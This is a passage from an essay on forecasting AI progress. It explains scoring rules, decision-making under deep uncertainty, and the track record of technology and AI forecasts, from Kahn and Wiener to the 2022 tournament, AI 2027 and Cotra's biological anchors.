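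He doesn't treat these points as decisive, and he cannot rule out transformative AI within nine months if AI proves good at improving itself. The case for "sooner" is stronger in programming and mathematics, where the faster recent trend has been more accurate than the slower one. For cognitive work as a whole, hidden steps are the more serious concern, because they keep turning up in trials of ordinary office work.

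A third reading is that surprises will make the effects larger. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* argues that large changes often follow when something crosses a threshold. If each person with a virus infects 0.9 others on average, 100 cases lead to about 1,000 in total and the outbreak ends. If each infects 1.1 others, the same 100 cases lead to almost 12,000 new cases in the fiftieth round of infection alone. The essay suggests that AI may cross such a threshold when it can adapt to new work faster than people can. Regulation and other obstacles would then delay the change but not prevent it, since AI and robots could eventually build an economy of their own, perhaps on an asteroid.

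The essay's author expects this to take decades and thinks that predictions of massive change within a few years are unrealistic, so larger effects need not arrive sooner. The average forecast can also be much larger than the most likely outcome. If there is a 90% chance that AI raises economic output by a tenth and a 10% chance that it multiplies output by ten, the average forecast is that output will double, but the most likely outcome is a rise of only a tenth. Effects can also be surprisingly small, as Hinton found with radiologists. The argument is a good reason to take extreme outcomes seriously, but the threshold is a conjecture.

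### Can "expect surprises" be wrong?

Popper (1962) complained that followers of Marx and Freud found support for their theories everywhere: "Whatever happened always confirmed it." "Expect surprises" has the same weakness, because either a breakthrough or a sudden stall would confirm it, and a quiet decade would not refute it.

The claim becomes testable if someone specifies how many surprises to expect. Suppose a forecaster picks twenty technological trends and uses a standard statistical method to calculate a 90% interval for each in 2030. If the method is right, about two of the twenty will fall outside their intervals. Someone who believes in surprises should expect more, say six. Provided the trends are reasonably independent, the chance of six or more misses is only about 1% if the method is right, and the chance of two or fewer is only about 4% if the believer is right, so the result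 could count against either view.

A forecast of a single event needs a date range, a probability and a definition that leaves little room for argument. The definition is often the hardest part. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* arguing that existing AI already counted as AGI. He disagrees, so a forecast of "AGI by 2030" might be right or wrong depending on who judges it. It is much easier to judge a forecast like "an 80% chance that, between 2028 and 2038, an AI system will pass a named test of a year's remote office work".

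A cautious forecaster could still avoid embarrassment by making every interval enormous. A scoring rule can discourage this. For 80% intervals, a standard one is:

penalty = width of the interval + 10 × years by which the event missed it

Suppose one forecaster predicts that an event will happen between 2028 and 2038, and another predicts between 2027 and 2127. If it happens in 2040, the first forecaster gets a penalty of 30 and the second gets 100. If it happens in 2050, the first gets 130 and the second still gets 100. Over many forecasts, forecasters do best by stating the range they actually believe.

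### The Collingridge dilemma

Governments and companies have to act long before anyone can check whether these forecasts were right. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The second half of the dilemma is much the same as Hughes's technological momentum.

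Shen (2026) argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because developers revise it quickly, outsiders cannot see how it reaches its results, it spreads across many industries, and one failure can set off others. But ignorance is not always the main problem. Public health experts warned about leaded petrol in 1925, two years after it went on sale, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. Better forecasts would not have helped much, since the companies that profited from leaded petrol had more influence than those who gave the warning.

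Putting numbers on the dilemma makes it less paralysing. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million to include from the start and $10 million to add once thousands of firms depend on the system. Waiting is cheaper on average only if the chance of needing the safeguard is below 20%. If there is also an even chance that the early version will address the wrong problem, the threshold rises to 40%. Officials can use this reasoning without exact odds, as long as they can judge whether the chance is above or below the threshold.

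Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct. Popper had recommended a similar approach, "piecemeal social engineering", which pursues one specific goal at a time so that mistakes are easy to notice and fix. The Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki proposes "experimental governance", in which regulators, developers and others affected by a technology work together from an early stage. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that regulators need the capacity to act early and then scale up their response as conditions change.

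Learning by correction depends on small mistakes coming before large ones. Ord warns that if AI made five years of progress in one year, society might not experience the manageable failures that normally prompt new rules. Correction is a good policy for gradual progress, but someone also has to plan for the possibility of sudden progress.

### Plans for several futures

*Robust decision making* is a way to plan when people cannot agree on the odds. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes using computers to test a strategy against a huge number of plausible futures instead of predicting which one will happen. Analysts look for the conditions in which the strategy fails, then revise the strategy and test it again. AI is an obvious candidate for this method. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has published scenarios for AI in 2030 that range from a plateau to accelerating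 progress, and *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) notes that the OECD could not rule out any of them.

A common way to compare plans is by *regret*, the difference between what a plan costs in a given future and what the best plan for that future would have cost. The figures here are invented, in billions of dollars, and include both preparation and damage:

| Plan | AI plateaus | Steady progress | Rapid progress | Largest regret |
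|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 30 | 100 | 60 |
| Prepare moderately | 10 | 15 | 50 | 10 |
| Crash programme | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Moderate preparation has the smallest worst-case regret. It also costs less on average than waiting if the chance of rapid progress is above one in six, whatever the odds of the other two futures. But it still carries some regret, because it wastes $10 billion if AI plateaus. Policymakers looking for "no-regrets" actions, as participants did at a 2025 forum described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), will usually have to accept a small regret instead.

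*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests investing in evaluation standards, monitoring and safety research because they would be useful in many scenarios. It also warns that many preparations would not be ready in time if the shortest credible forecasts are right. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, and on keeping its later options open. Girven and colleagues at RAND, the American policy institute that published that paper, ran 52 sessions in which policymakers, researchers and industry leaders rehearsed decisions by responding to one of nine imagined AI crises.

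Ord recommends dividing the work, so that some people prepare for AI arriving next year and others for AI arriving in the 2040s. A five-year project may lose half its expected value because AI could arrive first, but it is still the better choice if it would otherwise achieve ten times as much as a quick one. One reader of *Broad Timelines* accepts that forecasts should be wide but thinks most people should still focus on short timelines. Ord agrees that early arrival deserves extra weight, because the world would be least prepared for it, and that governments give it too little. But he worries that AI safety specialists may already be betting on early arrival rather than just giving it extra weight.

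The most troubling objection is that people can use wide uncertainty to justify any policy. If experts consider both 2028 and 2060 credible, a minister can pick whichever date suits the existing budget. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal, because the experts also think it may not erupt. The mayor needs both an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts soon and earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to build them.

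His answer deals with people who ignore a scenario, but others can abuse the method by adding one. *Model-based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* acknowledges that the choice of scenarios can be arbitrary, though methods exist for finding relevant ones. Suppose someone adds a catastrophe to the table that costs $1,000 billion after waiting, $500 billion after moderate preparation and $100 billion after a crash programme. The largest regret for moderate preparation rises from $10 billion to $400 billion, and the crash programme now looks best. Because the comparison ignores probability, this result holds however unlikely the catastrophe is.

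Restoring the probabilities limits this abuse. On these figures, the crash programme costs less on average than moderate preparation if the chance of catastrophe is above about 7%, whatever the odds of the other futures. At 1%, it would cost less only if rapid progress were also very likely. People who want the crash programme therefore have to argue for a specific probability of catastrophe, not just say that nobody can rule it out.

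## How accurate forecasts of technology and AI have been

The track record of past forecasters gives some indication of whether to rely on the judgment of people who give a date for advanced AI or a probability of catastrophe.

### How to score a forecast

To score a forecast, people must first agree on a *resolution rule*, which states what will count as the event happening. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), forecasters estimate when AI will solve one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The rule requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of the seven in September 2026, but the question stays open until a journal publishes it, so a forecaster who predicted 2026 could be right about when AI would solve a problem and still lose points.

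Readers can also misunderstand what forecasters were asked. In *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to estimate what share of panelists would say in 2030 that events most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress but later corrected that description. If every panelist were certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, the average would still be 23%, but the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero.

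For a quantity such as revenue, the error is the difference between the forecast and the result. For events that either happen or don't, the usual measure is the *Brier score*:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. In 2022, a group of experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. A group of superforecasters gave 2.3%. The experts' score is (0.086 − 1)², or 0.84, and the superforecasters' is 0.95. Both scores are very poor, but one event is little evidence of how accurate a forecaster is, since something with an 8.6%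 chance happens about one time in twelve.

With many forecasts, researchers can check *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. Well-calibrated forecasts can still be unhelpful. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.21, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. A forecaster who says 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest, and is right about those odds, is equally well calibrated but gets a better score of 0.09.

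Large groups can make well-calibrated forecasts. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, although they were biased in some highly consequential areas. Most of the questions had many close precedents, which forecasts of new technology often lack.

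### Technology forecasts before the AI boom

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, of the Hudson Institute, published a list of one hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a scale from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard.

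Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this as a rough statement of their confidence. In support, he notes that they gave odds as high as five to one, or 83%, to a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, so the main list should have had even better odds. If they gave each innovation on the main list a 92.5% chance, their average Brier score was about 0.47, nearly twice as bad as answering 50% every time.

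The comparison is a little unfair, because Kahn and Wiener denied that they were predicting any particular aspect of the future. Some items were also too vague to judge, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Muehlhauser adds that nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same hundred innovations, so we cannot know whether anyone else would have done better.

The accuracy of technology forecasts made in 1967 varied widely by field. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reports that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and widespread business use of computers, while the worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright attributes computing's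 better record to sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost, which were already under way by 1967 and continued afterward.

The economist John Kay had reached a similar view of the same forecasts in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He wrote that someone who extended the trends of 1966 in materials, transport, drugs and lifestyles would have expected far more change than occurred, and would have underestimated only electronics. He also observed that automated grocery stores were feasible but people didn't want them. Albright's advice to look for sustained trends is sound but easier to follow in hindsight, because the speed of airliners had also looked like a sustained trend before it levelled off.

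Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts did barely better than other people, even in their own fields. Predictions about the effects of technologies were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technologies themselves, which is good evidence for treating the two kinds of prediction separately.

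*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only two made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts that used quantitative methods were more accurate than those that didn't, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Still, some long-range forecasts have done well. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott et al.) assessed 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020 and rated their overall accuracy as quite high, though it differed greatly between information technologies and others.

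All these studies score past forecasts by people who rarely expected them to be scored. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Muehlhauser concludes that the available collections of forecasts share serious weaknesses, such as imprecise wording and missing probabilities. A hit rate also depends heavily on which forecasts people write down, because easy predictions raise it.

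Grading is another source of disagreement, as Kurzweil's forecasts show. In 1999 he published predictions for 2009, and in 2010 he judged 78% of them entirely correct. Volunteers organised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong rated about 42% as true or weakly true. A later group of volunteers judged about a quarter of his predictions for 2019 true or weakly true. Many of his misses were too early rather than absurd, but his own score is clearly too generous, and his longer-range predictions did worse.

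### Early AI forecasts and surveys of researchers

The best-known early forecasts of AI were far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, 29 years after their deadline. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

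Later researchers were more cautious when surveyed in large groups. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. They put the chance of machines outperforming people at every possible task at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060.

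The same researchers gave very different answers to nearly equivalent questions. Their 50% date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply was 2047, but their 50% date for when all occupations could be fully automated was 2116, almost seventy years later. Somebody who expects machines to do every task better and more cheaply by 2047 has little reason to think that automating any occupation will take until the next century. The size of the gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view and were influenced by the wording.

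Combining the answers adds further uncertainty. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gave only a few pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves, and both steps require judgment calls. Survey dates are useful for tracking how opinion changes, but a single date such as 2047 looks far more precise than it is.

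### The 2022 tournament

Researchers have recently begun collecting precise forecasts and scoring them. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast AI, climate, nuclear and biological risks in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the scores.

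Both groups had underestimated AI. Three of the AI questions concerned benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The table gives the probability each group assigned to the progress that occurred:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
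| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The same forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median domain expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. A general tendency to underestimate technology therefore cannot explain their errors in both areas.

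Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The typical forecaster in either group did not beat the simple rules of predicting that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. These rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but it still did not beat extrapolating the current trend.

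### A survey of AI enthusiasts

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, ran a survey around the start of 2025 with 421 forecasters. Epoch AI scored the results. The forecasters were mostly junior AI professionals, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They forecast where things would stand at the end of 2025:

| Question | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
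|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
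| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on benchmarks, except for a large miss on Cybench, which arose partly because some of them thought companies would avoid publicising high scores at hacking. They also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models, giving 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three, so the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before anyone could resolve the question.

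For the revenue forecast, the survey form gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, so the outdated number explains only a small part of the miss. Even people who expected AI to transform the world within a few years underestimated how much customers would pay for it.

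### The expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, has regularly surveyed 339 experts since mid-2025, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time, and to provide daily companionship to 15% of adults. Most of the forecasts are for 2030 or later, so it is too early to score the panel's overall accuracy.

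Several short-term forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* have already proved too low. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hardest problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The report notes that a new OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This result is less dramatic than it sounds, because there were only fifteen such problems and the model solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, but no more than one each.

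Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and eight hours by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

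The experts' median answers imply a doubling about every seven months for the remaining eight months of 2026, in line with the recent trend, and then one roughly every three years. The medians come from separate questions, so individual experts may not have held both views. Some may have had a good reason to expect a slowdown, such as limits on chips or money, but a slowdown this large needs an explicit argument.

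The panel has moved towards expecting larger effects. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the share of experts who thought the most likely outcome for 2040 was a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. The panel also forecast whether most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, defined as an affordable system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mostly non-physical occupation. The median forecasts were an 80% chance that this happens and, if it does, a date of 2050. Combining the two gives only about a 40% chance by 2050. Headlines that give 2050 as the expected date omit the 20% chance that it does not happen before 2100.

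### Todd's review

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

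Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. He predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the same date, but models had reached 53% a year early. His forecast that METR's 80% horizon would reach six hours by the end of 2026 looked on track. He may have been too optimistic about revenue, since he expected $225 billion for the leading companies.

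He gives two reasons for underestimating progress. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also thought about benchmark scores in percentage points. When scores are low and progress is exponential, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both double the share of problems solved, so a forecast that 10% will next rise to 12% is far too low.

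Todd's verdict on company leaders is more favorable than a count of their missed deadlines would suggest. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions, five of which had come due by September 2026. Only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal came true. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Hinton's about radiologists. Because the site selects the most prominent claims, its 20% hit rate doesn't show how accurate leaders usually are. It also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a complete miss, while Todd treats it as a small error. He finds that what leaders promised within six months usually took six to eighteen.

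### Mathematics, the largest miss

The worst recent forecasts concerned mathematical research. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports that the median answer was around 2054. OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, on 8 September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes an effort by as many as 10,000 AI agents, using many millions of dollars' worth of computing.

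LEAP's panel did better but was still surprised. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) notes that the panel disagreed widely, with the most optimistic quarter of experts giving 81% and the most pessimistic quarter giving 30%. Those two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.49, compared with 0.16 for the median. But the scores don't account for timing. If the yearly chance is constant, a 60% chance over fifteen years is about 6% a year. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

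Sceptics reasonably argued that Olympiad contestants spend an afternoon on problems that known methods can solve, whereas a mathematician can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem without solving it. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, said AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of them. Todd likewise expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that call for new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who expected a quick breakthrough. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

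Part of the forecasting error was about benchmarks too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites experts who gave AI even odds of scoring 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030. The 421 enthusiasts' one-year forecast for the same benchmark had been almost exactly right, which shows how quickly a good forecast can go out of date.

There were warnings before September. In May 2026, AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's claim about how many pairs of points in a finite set in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A mathematician writing in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) said he would have recommended the disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's best journals, if a human had written it. He bet that progress would not level off soon and that solutions to many more problems would soon follow, and within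 months he was proved right.

*AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) argues that mathematicians found AI's progress hard to picture partly because nobody understands well how modern AI systems work, which makes it hard to anticipate what the next ones will do. The essay also says that one of the best tests of research ability, which uses unpublished results from mathematicians' own work, is too new to extrapolate from. Without a theory or a long trend, forecasters tend to judge by how hard a task feels to people.

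AI has not solved everything it has tried. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes a set of 49 open problems, alongside the FrontierMath benchmark, to which nobody knew the answers. By autumn 2026 ten had solutions, five from AI alone and five from people working with AI. Referees had graded the problems in advance:

| Grade | Solved | Posed |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 6 | 22 |
| Solid result | 2 | 18 |
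| Major advance | 1 | 6 |
| Breakthrough | 1 | 3 |

The rate is 94% on a benchmark with known answers and 20% on open problems. Sceptics were right that the two are different, but wrong to assume that AI would take decades to get from one to the other. In this small sample, the problems that people considered most important were not clearly the least likely to be solved by AI.

### Two scenarios by Daniel Kokotajlo

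Some forecasters write a connected story instead of answering separate questions. In August 2021, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like". He wrote it by guessing what would happen in the next year, then treating that guess as true and guessing the year after. This is the 2021 forecast that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. Collier (2026) went through it with him in detail in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

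In "What 2026 Looks Like", published more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo predicted that chatbots would attract hype and earn revenue in 2023, that systems would work for longer before answering, and that useful AI assistants would arrive in 2026. He also described groups of cooperating models, which he called "bureaucracies" and which are close to what developers now call agents. His forecast that hundreds of millions of people would be talking to chatbots was too low. He expected no effect on GDP by 2026.

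Kokotajlo wrongly expected developers to build agents by training language models on games, but they used programming, mathematics and web research. He also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse. His largest error was predicting that a flood of AI propaganda would drive political groups onto separate internets. He accepts that this was probably wrong but is unsure how large the effect has been, because nobody outside the platforms can measure political bots well.

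A detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, because small doubts about each claim add up. Kokotajlo wrote one anyway because the exercise exposes gaps and raises questions that nobody had thought to ask. His essay is impressive evidence that someone could reason from language models to chatbots to agents. But people remember it partly because it came true, as with McCarthy's speech on computing as a utility. Kokotajlo also says he was lucky with the exact years.

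His later scenario, *AI 2027*, is a fairer test because people tracked it from its publication in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) measured the pace of events relative to the scenario, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 half as fast. In the scenario, a company was worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

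Lifland and Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%, which they raised to 75% in a preliminary update in July 2026. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% by mid-2025, against a forecast of 85%. Revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast in 2025 and much further ahead later. *AI 2027* forecast that the largest AI company would have $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026, when, by Todd's count, Anthropic had around $65 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but they published the figures they used.

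Progress at 65–75% of the predicted speed is a good result for such an aggressive forecast. In the story, AI goes from automating all programming to far exceeding human ability during 2027. At 65% of the pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. Nothing so far has tested the story's most important claim, that this last stage will be so fast.

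### One wrong number in the biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors estimated how much computation it would take to train AI as capable as people, using comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. It then estimated how quickly developers' *effective compute*, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, was growing and when it would reach that amount. The central estimate was in the 2050s.

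In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander argues that Cotra was right about the strange parts of her forecast but badly wrong about one ordinary parameter. She came close on spending and chip prices, but assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Later estimates put the improvement at about 200% a year, or a factor of 3. As a result, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she forecast.

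The effect is easy to see in a simplified version, in which human-level AI needs a trillion times the effective compute of 2020:

years needed = 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's figures | 3.6 | 22 |
| Her main source on algorithms, without adjustment | 4.7 | 18 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 | 13 |
| Epoch AI's later estimates | 10.7 | 12 |

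Cotra based her estimate of efficiency gains mainly on one study of image recognition, which compared six models and found that the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for advanced AI, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow task with a clear benchmark. Later work found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be found. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this estimate than on any other part of the model.

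A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggests that if Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress had been higher, social pressure might have led her to adjust something else until the date sounded reasonable. She did have other parameters to adjust. When she shortened her forecast in 2022, she listed about five changes, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress. Alexander replies that only one suitable study existed when she made her original forecast. The second row of the table supports him, since taking that study at face value would still have given a date years too late. Social pressure may have played a part, but this is hard to test, and the error can be explained without it.

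The model's larger fault was overconfidence. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had pointed out that the model used single values for important variables instead of ranges. If Cotra had let algorithmic progress range from 1.3-fold to 3-fold a year, the model would have given early dates much more weight.

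Nobody can check her main forecast date yet, because AI of the kind she described does not exist. Alexander compares her forecast with newer forecasts, which may also be wrong. The comparison of yearly growth rates is more reliable because it uses measured values. It shows that the model's design was sensible, but one input made its forecast wrong by ten years.

### Capabilities, money and society

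In these records, the direction of the error seems to depend on the subject. People who followed AI closely forecast most benchmarks well one year ahead. Two or three years ahead, nearly everyone expected slower progress than occurred, especially in mathematics. Revenue forecasts were also usually too low, even those made by enthusiasts.

Adoption surprised people less. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Most also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by 2026 and were right. Rapid growth in AI revenue is consistent with this, because $100 billion is about 0.3% of the American economy, and some of that money came from other countries.

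Forecasts tended to overestimate social reactions. There was less propaganda and public concern than predicted, at least up to the end of 2025. The evidence is thin, only one survey question and one person's scenario, but it agrees with Wise's much older finding that effects are harder to predict than inventions. *Futurism's Track Record*, based on a wide reading of old forecasts, similarly suggests that futurists judged feasibility better than conventional opinion did, but were often too early on dates and showed little ability to foresee long-term social consequences.

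The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the industry, has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions since 2018. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. In an analysis of the predictions made up to 2024, which gave half credit for partial hits, those about companies and products scored 75%, those about research 63%, and those about geopolitics and investment 38% each. The last two groups had only four predictions each, so changing one miss to a hit would raise a group's score by 25 points. Many of the misses were right about the direction but too early. In 2023, for instance, the report predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, but this happened later.

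Underestimating the pace of progress on average is a different error from overconfidence. When the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini scored people's answers to his own AI forecasting questions, he found that some people were too sure that AI would reach a milestone and others were too sure that it would not. Predicting earlier dates would help only the second group, while giving wider ranges would help both.

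### How much the scores prove

A tournament with hundreds of forecasters and dozens of questions provides less evidence than those numbers suggest, because many of the outcomes share a cause. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average chance of 9.7% to four AI results, all of which happened. If the results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 on the experts'. But all four depended on language models improving quickly. If the results were completely dependent on each other, the chance on the superforecasters' figures could be as high as 2.3%, or about 1 in 43, which is the lowest probability they gave any single result. The superforecasters still did badly, but their four misses are much closer to one mistake than to four separate ones.

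Small samples also make it hard to tell good forecasters from lucky ones. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to each of ten independent events and only six happen. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would see six or fewer happen about 12% of the time. If only sixty of a hundred such events happened, bad luck would no longer be a plausible explanation. No AI forecaster has a record of a hundred independent long-range forecasts.

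The AI Digest recruited its forecasters mostly through its newsletter and social media, so it attracted people who already expected rapid progress. Their success in forecasting benchmark scores doesn't clearly support their short timelines, because those who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected them sooner, though the difference was small enough to be chance. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what those scores mean for the economy.

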